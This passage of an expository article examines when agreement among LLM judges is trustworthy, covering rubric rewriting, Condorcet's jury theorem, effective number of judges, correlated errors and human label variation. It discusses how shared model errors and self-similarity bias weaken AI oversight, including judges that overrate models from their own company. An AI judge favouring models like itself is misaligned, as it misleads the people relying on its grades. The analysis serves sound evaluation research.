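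He and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure doesn't guarantee that a rule will keep its author's intended meaning, and they recommend a final human review. Reviewers would do better to compare verdicts than wordings. If the share of replies that pass jumps from 60% to 99% after a rewrite, the standard has changed, even if the wording looks similar. Entropy doesn't measure this change, because it is zero both when every reply passes and when every reply fails. It would also help to check that the judges still fail a few dozen replies that the rule's author has already judged to be violations.

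Changing a standard isn't necessarily wrong. The people who wrote Rule 2 may well decide that they never wanted lectures on torture in a pancake recipe. But they should make that decision themselves, because a procedure that rewards agreement will otherwise change the standard without them.

### Splitting a rule into yes-or-no checks

A rule such as "be accurate" combines several questions, and two judges may agree on each answer but combine the answers differently. For the curriculum, judges could be asked separately whether the reply contains a false statement and whether it leaves out a well-established theory that belongs to the subject. o3 and Claude would probably both answer no to the first question and yes to the second. Whoever writes the rule can then decide once whether an omission counts as a violation, instead of leaving each judge to decide for every reply.

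In the studies discussed so far, the highest agreement on single cases came from short checklists of checks like these, which Choi and colleagues used for questions about pictures. But asking for a yes or a no isn't enough by itself. In the comparison of six safety criteria, the judges also answered yes-or-no questions, and on the requests about violence and crime they agreed closely about refusals but hardly better than chance about cultural sensitivity. A check works if it asks about something the judge can find in the text, but "Is the reply culturally sensitive?" only restates the original vague rule as a question.

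Splitting a rule into checks also gives judges more chances to disagree. If two judges agree on each of ten checks 95% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all ten in only about 60% of cases. This does little harm if the score is the percentage of checks passed, because one disagreement changes it by ten points. But if failing any check fails the whole reply, one disagreement can reverse the verdict.

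Some criteria are hard to split, and a team may prefer to drop them. He et al. cite a legal precedent, the void-for-vagueness doctrine, under which American courts strike down laws too unclear to guide behaviour. *CalibratedRubric* similarly removes criteria on which a panel is seldom unanimous. This raises agreement, but the judges no longer assess the qualities those criteria covered. A medical rubric might lose "shows appropriate concern for the patient" and keep "mentions the dosage", although the first may matter more to patients.

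### Examples and precedents

Examples can convey a standard that is hard to put into words. According to OpenAI's account of its approach, most examples in the Model Spec are short and pair a compliant reply with a non-compliant one, often for a difficult, borderline request. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant reply supplies the plan, while the non-compliant one first raises ethical questions about the business. OpenAI keeps the number of examples small and selects the most informative.

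Including examples seems sensible, but they have clear limits. The three judges in the study by Zhang and colleagues had the complete Model Spec, including its examples, yet their kappa was only 0.42. Nobody can tell how much the examples raised kappa without testing the same judges on the same document with the examples removed.

An example also settles other cases only if the judges agree on which cases resemble it. In one of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, a user wants an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and all five OpenAI models refuse. Zhang and colleagues consider the refusals a violation, partly because they see the tobacco example as directly analogous. Another reader could object that a business plan for a legal product needn't contain falsehoods, whereas this essay would have to. Both readers accept the tobacco example but disagree about whether it covers the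 essay. As in Westen's argument about equality, they need a standard for which cases are alike, and an example supplies one only if its author explains which features decided the verdict.

The choice of examples also matters. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the new examples in the October 2026 version, several considerations all support the same answer, so they don't teach a reader what to do in a difficult case. An example that every judge already agrees on can't increase agreement. The most useful examples are probably cases the judges currently disagree on, each with a ruling and a reason.

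In a system of precedent, the rule's author decides some of the disputed cases after each audit and adds them to a file, and every judge receives the closest ones along with each new case. OpenAI makes a related comparison, noting that a written constitution can't anticipate every case and that real systems of government also rely on explicit rulings. An advantage of precedents is that they leave the rule's wording unchanged. But a mistaken ruling will mislead the whole panel at once, and agreement statistics will improve as a result. The file therefore needs a way to overrule earlier decisions, as courts can.

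### Training the judges

Organisations that employ human raters also train them. In what psychologists call *frame-of-reference training*, raters learn what performance at each score level looks like, score practice cases, then compare their scores with an expert's and hear the reasons for any difference. The aim is for all raters to have the same understanding of what a 3 or a 4 is. Calibration sessions for essay markers work in much the same way.

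The closest equivalent for an AI judge is a prompt containing practice cases with their correct scores and an explanation of each. The model receives this prompt with every case, so the effect doesn't fade over an afternoon as it might for a tired human marker. But a judge may learn the wrong thing from the examples, such as rewarding length if all the high-scoring ones happen to be long. A team can check for this by keeping some expert-scored cases out of the prompt and measuring whether the examples improve the judges' agreement on those cases, both with each other and with the expert.

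Anand needed a much smaller panel after replacing a generic rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers, which suggests that a fuller prompt can help a lot. All three changed together, so the result doesn't show which one helped. Reference answers differ from scored examples because they show the judge what a correct answer to the same question contains.

A more thorough method is to train the judges on a shared set of labelled cases. This can work because two pass-or-fail judges that each match the labels on 95% of cases can disagree with each other on at most 10%. That limit applies only to cases like those in the training set. Training can also make judges agree more with each other without making them agree much more with people.

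Training models on the same document does not guarantee that they will read it alike. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec, but its five models often responded very differently to the scenarios that Zhang and colleagues wrote. A separate model rated how strongly each reply favoured or opposed a value, on a scale from 0 to 6. After removing similar scenarios, the researchers still had 26,295 in which the ratings of the five models' replies had a standard deviation of at least 1.5 points. This is imperfect evidence about judges, because the models were answering requests, not grading replies, and they differ in age and size. It does suggest that models can learn from the same text and still apply it differently.

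### Discussion between judges

When human raters disagree, they often talk it over, and AI judges can do the same by reading each other's verdicts and reasons. This nearly always increases agreement, but it may not make the verdicts more accurate. If every judge adopts the first judge's verdict, the panel will be unanimous but only as accurate as that judge.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, measured what happens when models communicate. Their agents answered questions with known answers rather than grading work, so the results apply to judges only by analogy. They made 20 agents by combining four small open models (8 to 14 billion parameters) with five prompt styles. The agents worked alone, in a "debate" where each saw all the others' answers and could revise its own, or in a "chain" where each saw the answers of all those before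 it.

Communication made the agents more likely to be right or wrong together. When two agents with different models and prompts worked alone, the correlation between their correctness was about 0.35. It was about 12 points higher in a debate and 18 points higher in a chain.

Debate improved the answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but barely did so on TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions. The published rates imply that on GSM8K, agents working alone were right about 81% of the time, and that out of every 100 answers, debate corrected about 11 wrong ones and spoiled about five right ones. On TruthfulQA, agents working alone were right only about 22% of the time. In a chain, about seven answers in 100 went from wrong to right and about seven from right to wrong. Accuracy rose by only 0.6 points while the agents came to agree more, so their agreement was a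 poor guide to accuracy.

Huang and colleagues call this false consensus, but their results don't count against all discussion. They compared the share of agents supporting the winning answer with how often that answer was right. Averaged over five tests, the gap was 18.0 points for agents working alone, 19.5 after a chain and 14.6 after a debate, though it varied widely from test to test. Independent agents had a gap because the share supporting the winning answer was often too low. On the mathematics problems, wrong answers were scattered over many numbers, so an answer with half the votes was usually right. Pass-or-fail judges don't have this advantage, since every judge that gets a case wrong gives the same verdict.

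Huang and colleagues propose a program that estimates how much to trust a panel's answer by comparing the agents' answers after communication with the ones they gave alone. Given one right and one wrong panel answer, it assigned more confidence to the right one about 84% of the time, compared with 73% for a count of votes. The comparison with the independent answers contributed little of this gain: adding it to a version that used only the answers after communication raised the figure from 81.3% to 81.9%. The program needs training questions with known answers, which a team that relies on a panel may not have.

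Recording each judge's verdict before any discussion is worthwhile, because it can't be recovered afterwards. Essay markers usually discuss practice papers and then score the real ones alone, and AI judges can do the same. They discuss a sample of disputed cases until it is clear which sentence of the rule they disagree about. Whoever wrote the rule then decides what it means, and fresh copies of the judges score the remaining cases separately under the clarified rule.

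## Does agreement between judges show that they are right?

When two judges agree on a case with one right verdict, either both are right or both have made the same mistake, and their verdicts alone don't show which. How strongly their agreement suggests that they are right depends on how accurate the judges are and how often they err on the same cases.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose half of all cases deserve to pass, and a judge gives the right verdict 80% of the time on good and bad cases alike. If it passes a case, the odds are 4 to 1 that the case deserves to pass. If a second, equally good judge also passes the case, and the two make their mistakes independently, the odds rise to 16 to 1 (4 × 4), a probability of 94%. A third pass makes them 64 to 1. But if the second and third judges had copied the first, the odds would still be 4 to 1.

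The French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem about majority votes in 1785 that rests on the same idea. A group votes between two options, one of which is correct, and each voter is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. For an odd number $k$ of voters, the majority is right with probability

$$P_k = \sum_{i > k/2} \binom{k}{i} p^i (1-p)^{k-i}.$$

If each judge's probability $p$ of being right is above one half, the probability of a correct majority grows with the number of judges $k$ and approaches 1. Nine judges who are each right 80% of the time would produce a correct majority 98% of the time, and nine who are each right 67.5% of the time would do so 87% of the time. If $p$ is below one half, adding judges makes a correct majority less likely.

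The jury theorem applies only if voters are independent and competent, meaning right more often than wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that these two conditions are in fundamental tension. Voters on the same case see the same evidence, and if it is misleading, many of them will make the same mistake. We can restore independence by considering misleading cases separately, but on those cases a typical voter may be wrong more often than right.

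Suppose 90% of cases are ordinary, and each judge is right on 80% of them. The other 10% contain a trap, such as a fluent answer built on a false premise, and each judge is right on only 20% of those. Suppose also that the judges err independently within each group. A single judge is then right 74% of the time, and a majority of nine is right 88% of the time. Adding judges cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 90%, because a large panel is almost always wrong about the traps. Even when all nine judges agree, they are right only 90% of the time. If nine judges with 74% accuracy were fully independent, the odds that a unanimous verdict was right would be more than 10,000 to 1.

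### The effective number of judges

The *effective number of judges* is the number of independent judges who would carry as much information as the panel does. To derive it, let $E_j$ be 1 if judge $j$ is wrong about a case and 0 if it is right. Suppose all $k$ judges have the same error rate, so that each $E_j$ has the same variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\varphi$ be the average correlation between two judges' errors. The share of the panel that is wrong, $\bar{E}$, then has variance

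$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{E}) = \frac{1}{k^2}\left[k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\varphi\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1 + (k-1)\varphi\right].$$

For $m$ independent judges, the variance would be $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives

$$m = k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}.$$

The formula comes from survey research, where polling ten people from one household gives less information than polling ten people from different households. The $k$ judges count as $k$ when $\varphi = 0$ and as one when $\varphi = 1$.

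Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to a panel of nine AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.391:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = \frac{9}{4.13} \approx 2.2.$$

Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help. As $k$ grows, the effective number of judges approaches $1/\varphi$, which is about 2.6 here, and five judges already give nearly 2.0.

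The effective number of judges describes how much the share of wrong judges varies from case to case, but it doesn't determine how accurate the panel is. In the example with traps, the correlation between two judges' errors is 0.17, so nine judges count as 3.8 independent ones. That is considerably better than 2.2, but one unanimous verdict in ten is still wrong.

### Nine judges and a hundred annotators

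Kohli's panel had nine judges from seven model families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, Qwen3 32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Instead of grading work, each judge read two short texts and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The main test used 1,000 pairs from the MNLI collection. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the most common human label counted as correct.

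The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of pairs. A simulation of independent judges with the same error patterns predicted about 94%. The simulated figure is higher than the 87% that Condorcet's formula gives for nine judges with the average accuracy of 67.5%, because there were three possible labels. Independent judges who are wrong would often split between the two wrong labels, so the right one could win with only four of the nine votes.

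All nine judges gave the same label on 319 pairs, and that label was correct on 290 of them (90.9%) and wrong on 29. On another 22 pairs, all nine were wrong but disagreed on which wrong label to give. Every judge was therefore wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. In about half of the shared mistakes, the judges saw a contradiction where most people saw none, although "contradiction" was the right label for only 16.5% of the pairs.

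These figures count a judge's answer as an error if it differs from the most common human answer. If 55 people out of 100 see a neutral pair and 45 see a contradiction, a judge that answers "contradiction" is counted as wrong even though it agrees with nearly half of the people. The pairs came from ChaosNLI, a dataset that *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) introduced to study human disagreement. They were MNLI pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed, so many of the panel's shared errors may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence.

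Ambiguity doesn't fully explain the low effective number. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, it rose only to 2.7. It was 2.5 on ChaosNLI's questions about which explanation of a story is more likely, a set that was included whole rather than selected for disagreement. It was 2.0 on RewardBench, where one of two answers is known to be better, even though the panel was right 92.7% of the time. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the effective number from 2.2 to 1.9.

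Kohli also tested whether the judges make the same errors because some pairs are harder for everyone. Shuffling each judge's errors among pairs with similar levels of human disagreement left an average correlation of 0.06, far below the actual 0.39. But this controls only for what people find hard. Cong, Hahn and colleagues found almost no relation between the cases that divide people and those that divide AI judges, so many pairs may be hard for models without being hard for people. That would help explain the shared errors, but it would matter little to anyone relying on the panel, because the judges would still agree on the same wrong verdicts.

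Human annotators seem to repeat one another's mistakes less than AI judges do. Ten labels drawn at random from the hundred counted as 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset, which implies an average correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. Random draws can't show whether particular people share habits across many pairs, so a fixed panel of ten colleagues might count as fewer independent votes.

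A much larger panel doesn't solve the problem. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used 32 models on the same three datasets, and their effective number was still only 2.0 to 2.2. The paper also used a measure better suited to ambiguous cases: how closely the split in the panel's votes matches the split in human opinion. If 60% of people choose one label and 40% another, the panel should ideally divide in the same proportion. By this measure, the 32 judges did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people. On a set of comments that people had rated for toxicity, another panel of 32 did as well as 1.5 people.

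### How often models share a wrong answer

Two earlier studies examined far more models on multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. The average was 60% for 71 models on one public leaderboard, where choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. It was 42% for 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options and random choice would give 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

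Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that works like kappa. If model 1 gives option $o$ a probability of $p_1(o)$ and model 2 gives it $p_2(o)$, the observed agreement on a question is

$$\sum_o p_1(o)\,p_2(o).$$

The measure averages this over the questions and corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does. Here, chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their wrong answers evenly. Two accurate models therefore don't count as similar just because both are usually right. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its group. Mistakes were more similar among the more accurate models.

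Flaws in the questions could explain part of this trend. If the answer key is wrong on 3% of them, two models that both give the right answer will be marked wrong together on those questions. This barely matters for models that miss half the questions, but it would account for more than half the errors of a model that misses only 5%. One wrong option may also be more tempting than the rest, to people as well as models. Goel and colleagues found similarity only slightly higher on harder questions, which counts against difficulty as the main cause but doesn't rule out errors in the key. Both studies used models that are well over a year old, so their exact figures may not apply to current judges.

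Shared mistakes distort grading as well as voting. Suppose a judge with no answer key marks an answer correct whenever it matches its own. The judge would answer 80% of the questions correctly, and the model it grades 60%. Both are right on 55% and both are wrong on 15%. If they give the same wrong answer on a third of the questions they both get wrong, the model's grade is 55% plus 5%, or 60%, which matches its true accuracy. If they do so on 60% of those questions, the grade is 64%. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real data, where judges overestimated models weaker than themselves, particularly those from the same company, and underestimated stronger ones.

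Judges can favour a model similar to themselves over a better one. In an experiment by Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5 72B graded open-ended answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama had scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the same questions and the 7B model only 41%. Across nine judges and 39 models, models more similar to a judge tended to get higher grades from it, even after controlling for accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65.

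### Judges from different companies

Building the panel from different model families seems to help less than people expect. On Kohli's panel, errors correlated only slightly more within a family than between families. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that, contrary to its prediction, a Gemma judge and a large Qwen judge made more similar mistakes than two Qwen judges of different sizes. That comparison involved very few models.

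Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why even a real reduction in correlation may achieve little. If two judges wrongly accept shares $a$ and $b$ of the false claims they see, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share that both accept is

$$ab + \rho\sqrt{ab(1-a)(1-b)}.$$

The first term is the share of false claims that both judges would accept if their errors were independent, and the second is the share that correlation adds. Suppose each judge accepts 20% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, the share that both accept is 9.8%. Replacing one judge with an equally accurate one from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26 and the share to 8.2%. Replacing it instead with a judge that accepts only 10% of false claims would lower the share to 6.3%, even if the correlation stayed at 0.36.

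Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge claims known to be true or false, and read the models' verdicts from both their internal activity and their written answers. With one method of reading the internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A team choosing a second judge should therefore consider its accuracy before its manufacturer.

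### Agreeing on something other than what people see

Judges can share more than isolated mistakes. They may all respond to some quality that people care less about, and their agreement will then look exactly like agreement among good judges. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee and colleagues tested for this with 1,182 chatbot answers in eight Indian languages. Five AI judges and three people rated each answer on three criteria. The study treats linguistic acceptability and hallucination as subjective, while task quality depends on constraints that a rater can check. The average correlations between single raters were:

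| Criterion | Two AI judges | Two people | A judge and a person | Last figure as a share of the human one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucination | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |

On the two subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another about as well as people agreed with one another, but they agreed with people much less. If judges and people had all been rating the same quality with independent errors, the correlation between a judge and a person would be the geometric mean of the first two columns. For linguistic acceptability that would be 0.36, but the actual correlation was 0.21. Dividing the actual correlation by the expected one estimates how closely the quality the judges were all rating matches the quality people were all rating. This ratio is 0.58 for linguistic acceptability,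 0.67 for hallucination and 0.83 for task quality.

The difference between subjective and checkable criteria is large, but the study has only one checkable criterion, so something else about task quality might explain the difference. The low figures for hallucination are also a little surprising, since people can presumably look up whether a statement is true, though perhaps they often didn't.

#### The matched reference

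The same data make the judges look better if we compare each one with the average of the three human raters. The correlation on task quality is then 0.519, higher than the 0.474 between two people. This doesn't show that the judges are better than people, because averaging removes much of the raters' individual noise, which makes the average easier to match than a single rater.

The study avoids this with a *matched reference*. It holds out one of the three human raters, averages the other two, and compares both the judge and the held-out rater with that average. On task quality, the judge's correlation with the average is 0.49 and the held-out rater's is 0.55. The figures are 0.29 and 0.44 on hallucination, and 0.25 and 0.43 on linguistic acceptability. The study reports each correlation as the angle whose cosine equals it, so unrelated scores are at 90 degrees and a judge that ranks answers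 more like people do has a smaller angle.

Averaging several judges improves these correlations up to a limit. If one judge has a correlation of $r_1$ with the reference and the judges correlate with one another at $r_{JJ}$, the average of $k$ judges has a correlation of

$$\frac{r_1\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1 + (k-1)\,r_{JJ}}},$$

which approaches $r_1/\sqrt{r_{JJ}}$. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no number of these judges would match a single person on either subjective criterion. They assume that the gain from each extra judge shrinks by a constant factor, which is too pessimistic. The formula fits their results for one to five judges on hallucination well, and has a limit of about 0.49, so eight or nine such judges might match one person's 0.44. The study's main point survives, because an equally unlimited panel of people would reach 0.73.

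#### Training that widens the scores

Mukherjee and colleagues also trained three open models on human ratings of health advice. Training increased the spread of the judges' scores from about a third of the human spread to slightly more than the human spread. But the angle between the judges' and human scores hardly changed from 87 or 88 degrees, and the average correlation rose only from 0.08 to 0.13.

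These results are compatible because a judge can spread out its scores without agreeing more with people. A judge that gave three answers 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 and now gives them 2, 3 and 4 uses more of the scale but ranks them in the same order, so its correlation with people's scores is unchanged. The study divides each change in scores into a stretch of the judge's original pattern, a turn towards the human scores, and a remainder. For two of the three models, stretch made up 17% to 30% of the squared change. At most 3.5% was a turn towards the human scores, and most of the rest was reshuffling.

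Training probably taught the models more about how often people use each score than about which answers deserve which score. The 3.5% figure understates the turn, though, because it comes from squared distances and corresponds to a step about 19% as long as the whole change. The human scores also combined several annotators' ratings without recording who gave which, so nobody can tell how well a person would have done on the same test. The best result, a correlation of 0.18, came from a trained model that also saw human-rated examples in its prompt, but the study tested this with only one of the three models.

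### Different designs with the same mistakes

A judge with a different design might make different mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch compared two *decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, with three ordinary language models, which reason before answering. The decision models were Jev and Perplexity's open model Decider. The language models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The comparison covered about 5,000 judgments from seven benchmarks with human labels.

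On each of seven test sets with graded scales, Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 mistakes about which Jev was most confident. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these 84 cases, and 96.0% of the verdicts matched Jev's wrong answer. For Decider's most confident mistakes, the figure was 86.5%. To estimate how often the answers would match if the errors were independent, Rao and Callison-Burch counted how often each language model gave the same wrong answer on other cases with the same criterion and the same human label. The estimates were 50.3% for Jev and 47.9% for Decider. More expensive versions of the language models still repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident mistakes and 79.8% of Decider's.

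Picking the most confident mistakes makes the overlap look larger than it usually is. A model is most confident where the text seems to point clearly to one answer, and other judges tend to favor the same answer. Across all of Jev's mistakes on the graded scales, the excess over the baseline was smaller but still large, at 19 to 34 percentage points on six test sets and 9 on the seventh.

The data can't show why the judges make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions that the rubric doesn't mention. On a set of essays by English learners, more than a third of the human scores were at the top two levels, while Jev and the three language models gave almost no scores that high. The raters may have understood the top level as "excellent for a learner", while the judges took its description literally. The judges also read rewritten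 rubrics instead of the raters' instructions. The shared mistakes could also come from a reluctance to give top scores, an over-literal reading of the criteria, or similar training. Decider, for instance, was trained partly on examples labelled by a model closely related to GPT-5.6 Luna.

Human disagreement could also explain some of the overlap. Where several people had rated each case, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident mistakes were on cases the raters disagreed on. A judge that differs from the majority on such a case may have a reasonable view.

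These explanations call for different remedies. If the raters followed an unwritten convention, adding it to the rubric should help every judge. If the cause is similar training, a better rubric may change little. Rao and Callison-Burch propose giving the same rubric to untrained people. If they make the same mistakes as the judges, the rubric is probably missing something. Either way, a second judge that repeats the first one's confident mistakes can't correct them. Letting a decision model handle the easy cases and passing the rest to a language model saved money but gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

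### Panels still beat the average judge

Supporters of panels can accept all this and still argue that a panel is better than one judge. In 2024, Pat Verga and colleagues proposed replacing a single large judge with a panel of smaller models from different families. According to Kohli, their panels did better than an average judge across six datasets, but were not compared with the best judge.

For numerical scores, the supporters are right as a matter of algebra. If the judges' scores for a case are $s_1, \ldots, s_k$, with average $\bar{s}$, and the correct score is $h$, then

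$$(\bar{s} - h)^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_j (s_j - h)^2 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_j (s_j - \bar{s})^2.$$

When a panel's score is the average of its judges' scores, its squared error equals the judges' average squared error minus the variance of their scores. By this measure, the panel can never be worse than the average judge, whether or not the judges' errors are independent. The improvement comes entirely from disagreement, so averaging judges that always give the same score does not reduce the error.

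Majority votes carry no such guarantee, but they usually help too. On the MNLI pairs, Kohli's panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 67.5% for its average member. The best judge did about as well as the panel there, at 71.8%, and clearly beat it on the two other datasets, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. *SLMJury* (2026) tried all ten possible panels of three from its five best small judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 points more than the best single judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5% correctly.

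A team needs labelled cases to identify its best judge. Without them, a panel is a safer choice than a single judge of unknown quality. With a few hundred labelled cases, the team may do better using its best judge alone, and will pay for one verdict instead of nine.

More sophisticated ways of combining votes don't remove the need for labels. The *Dawid–Skene method* estimates each judge's accuracy from the pattern of agreement between the judges' verdicts and gives more weight to those it rates as more accurate. If most of the panel shares a mistake, the method will give the judges who avoid it low ratings. On the MNLI pairs, it lowered the accuracy of Kohli's panel from 72.0% to 70.7%. Even a method that used the correct labels to set the weights reached only 72.2%.

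### When agreement is good evidence

An Amazon project shows that judges with correlated errors can still be very reliable together. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) had seven models, each with three different prompts, check 12,726 product descriptions. Each of the 21 judges decided whether a text supported a stated fact about the product, such as its colour, contradicted it, or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which made the 21 judges equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Yet the majority verdict was more accurate than any single judge, and an expert who checked 100 cases on which all 21 had agreed overturned none of them.

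The effective number was about the same as on the MNLI pairs, where 9% of unanimous verdicts were wrong. What differed was the task. A product title either says "silver finish" or it doesn't, so the judges had few chances to be wrong together. To know how far to trust a unanimous verdict, we need to compare how often all the judges are right with how often they all make the same mistake:

$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{unanimous}) = \frac{\Pr(\text{all right})}{\Pr(\text{all right}) + \Pr(\text{all make the same mistake})}.$$

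On the MNLI pairs this is 290/(290 + 29), or 90.9%. The judges' verdicts are enough to calculate the total of 319, but labels are needed to split it into 290 and 29.

*SynthAVE* also shows that figures meant to test agreement can themselves depend on it. The study reports that the majority matched expert labels in 95.0% of cases. But the method that created the descriptions also labelled them, and when the majority agreed with a label, the study accepted it as correct without review. An expert saw only the 1,416 cases where the two differed, and sided with the majority in 786 of them. Scarinci and colleagues then checked 400 of the accepted cases and estimated that about 2.4% of all accepted labels were wrong. Counting those as errors lowers the majority's accuracy to about 93%.

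Agreement is most informative when the judges can check the answer against material they have been given, and when earlier tests on similar cases show that they are seldom wrong together. It is also more informative when wrong answers can differ from one another, as they did on the mathematics problems in the study by Huang, Li and colleagues, than when the only verdicts are pass and fail. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) makes the same point about reasoning problems.

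The direction of a shared bias also matters. In Sunkavalli's study, all 11 judges were stricter than trained raters on the English essays. If such a panel unanimously gives an essay a high score, the score is probably deserved, because the judges gave it despite their bias. A unanimous low score is weaker evidence of the essay's quality. Similarly, a team using Kohli's panel should be more suspicious of a unanimous "contradiction" than of a unanimous vote for either of the other two labels.

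Agreement is least useful as evidence of correctness when the criteria are subjective or a mistake is easy to miss. In Afrasyab's medical study, for example, all four judges passed some answers that clinicians rejected. The judges had to notice that something was missing from a conversation, which is easy to overlook when the answer is fluent.

### Labels for the cases that nobody disputes

Teams often have people review only the cases on which the judges disagree. This settles disputes efficiently but misses any mistake that every judge makes. People can find such mistakes by checking a random sample of unanimous cases. If they check $n$ of them and find no mistakes, the true error rate among unanimous cases is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For the 100 unanimous cases checked in *SynthAVE*, that limit is about 3%. Checking 300 without finding a mistake would have lowered it to about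 1%. It makes sense to sample unanimous passes and fails separately, because their error rates may be very different.

Labels on all kinds of cases make it possible to calculate the judges' error correlations, and Kohli's estimate of the effective number settled down after about 200 cases. For a subjective criterion, at least two people have to rate each case separately to show how well people agree with one another, and a matched reference needs three. Otherwise a low correlation between judges and people could just mean that the people are inconsistent.

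Some shared errors can be found without human labels. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, for example the claim that one number is smaller than another with the claim that it is larger, and show the judges each claim separately. A judge that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two judges that each accept both have accepted the same false claim. If this happens on 6 pairs out of 100, the judges share an error on at least 6% of the pairs.

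The true figure may be much higher, because this check misses judges that are consistent but wrong, accepting a false claim and rejecting its true opposite. After adjusting the models' written verdicts for a general tendency to say yes, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the check could prove that only 11% were false. The check also needs claims with a clear opposite, which an essay score doesn't have.

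For factual claims, a team can send some unanimous verdicts to a judge that has the relevant documents. *JuryProbe* (2026) does this when a panel without sources accepts a claim and the risk of a shared mistake seems high. Even if the extra judge is no more capable than the others, the documents may let it catch a mistake that all of them made.

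## When is disagreement between judges legitimate or useful?

A team might not want its judges to agree on everything, even if it could make them. Some cases have more than one acceptable verdict. Judges who make different mistakes can correct each other, which they can't do if they always agree. If every employer screens applicants by the same standard, the same people may be rejected by all of them.

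### Cases with more than one acceptable verdict

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) defines *human label variation* as plausible variation in the labels people give. The paper gives the example of someone who is asked by a friend whether everything is OK and answers "I'm just mad at my agent", which careful readers could take as a yes or as a no. Such variation can arise because the text is ambiguous, the labeller is unsure, people have different views, or several answers are correct. Errors, such as slips of attention, don't count. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the different views can't all hold.

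Researchers usually remove variation in people's labels by taking the majority label or dropping the cases on which people differ. Plank argues that they should keep every person's label and use the full set to train and test models, but acknowledges that it is difficult to separate plausible variation from error.

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examined how this variation affects the choice of an AI judge. They call a rating task *indeterminate* if some cases have more than one correct rating. Most studies use a *forced choice*, in which people must pick one option. Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking for a *response set* instead, in which each person marks every option they find reasonable.

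People may give different forced-choice labels because they interpret a case differently, lose attention, or find two options reasonable and have to pick one. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even if nobody makes a mistake, forced choices don't reveal which options people find reasonable. The exception is a task that offers an answer for every combination of options, such as a "maybe" for people who would accept both yes and no.

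To see why this matters, suppose people rate two comments for toxicity:

| Answers that a person finds reasonable | Comment 1 | Comment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only "toxic" | 30% | 30% |
| Only "not toxic" | 30% | 70% |
| Both | 40% | 0% |

If people who accept both answers always choose "not toxic", the forced choices on each comment are 30% "toxic" and 70% "not toxic". A platform that wants to hide any comment that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic should hide comment 1, which 70% could call toxic, and keep comment 2. A judge that calls neither comment toxic matches both majority labels but wrongly keeps comment 1. A judge that calls only comment 1 toxic makes both decisions correctly but matches only one majority label, so a team that relied on these labels would choose the worse judge.

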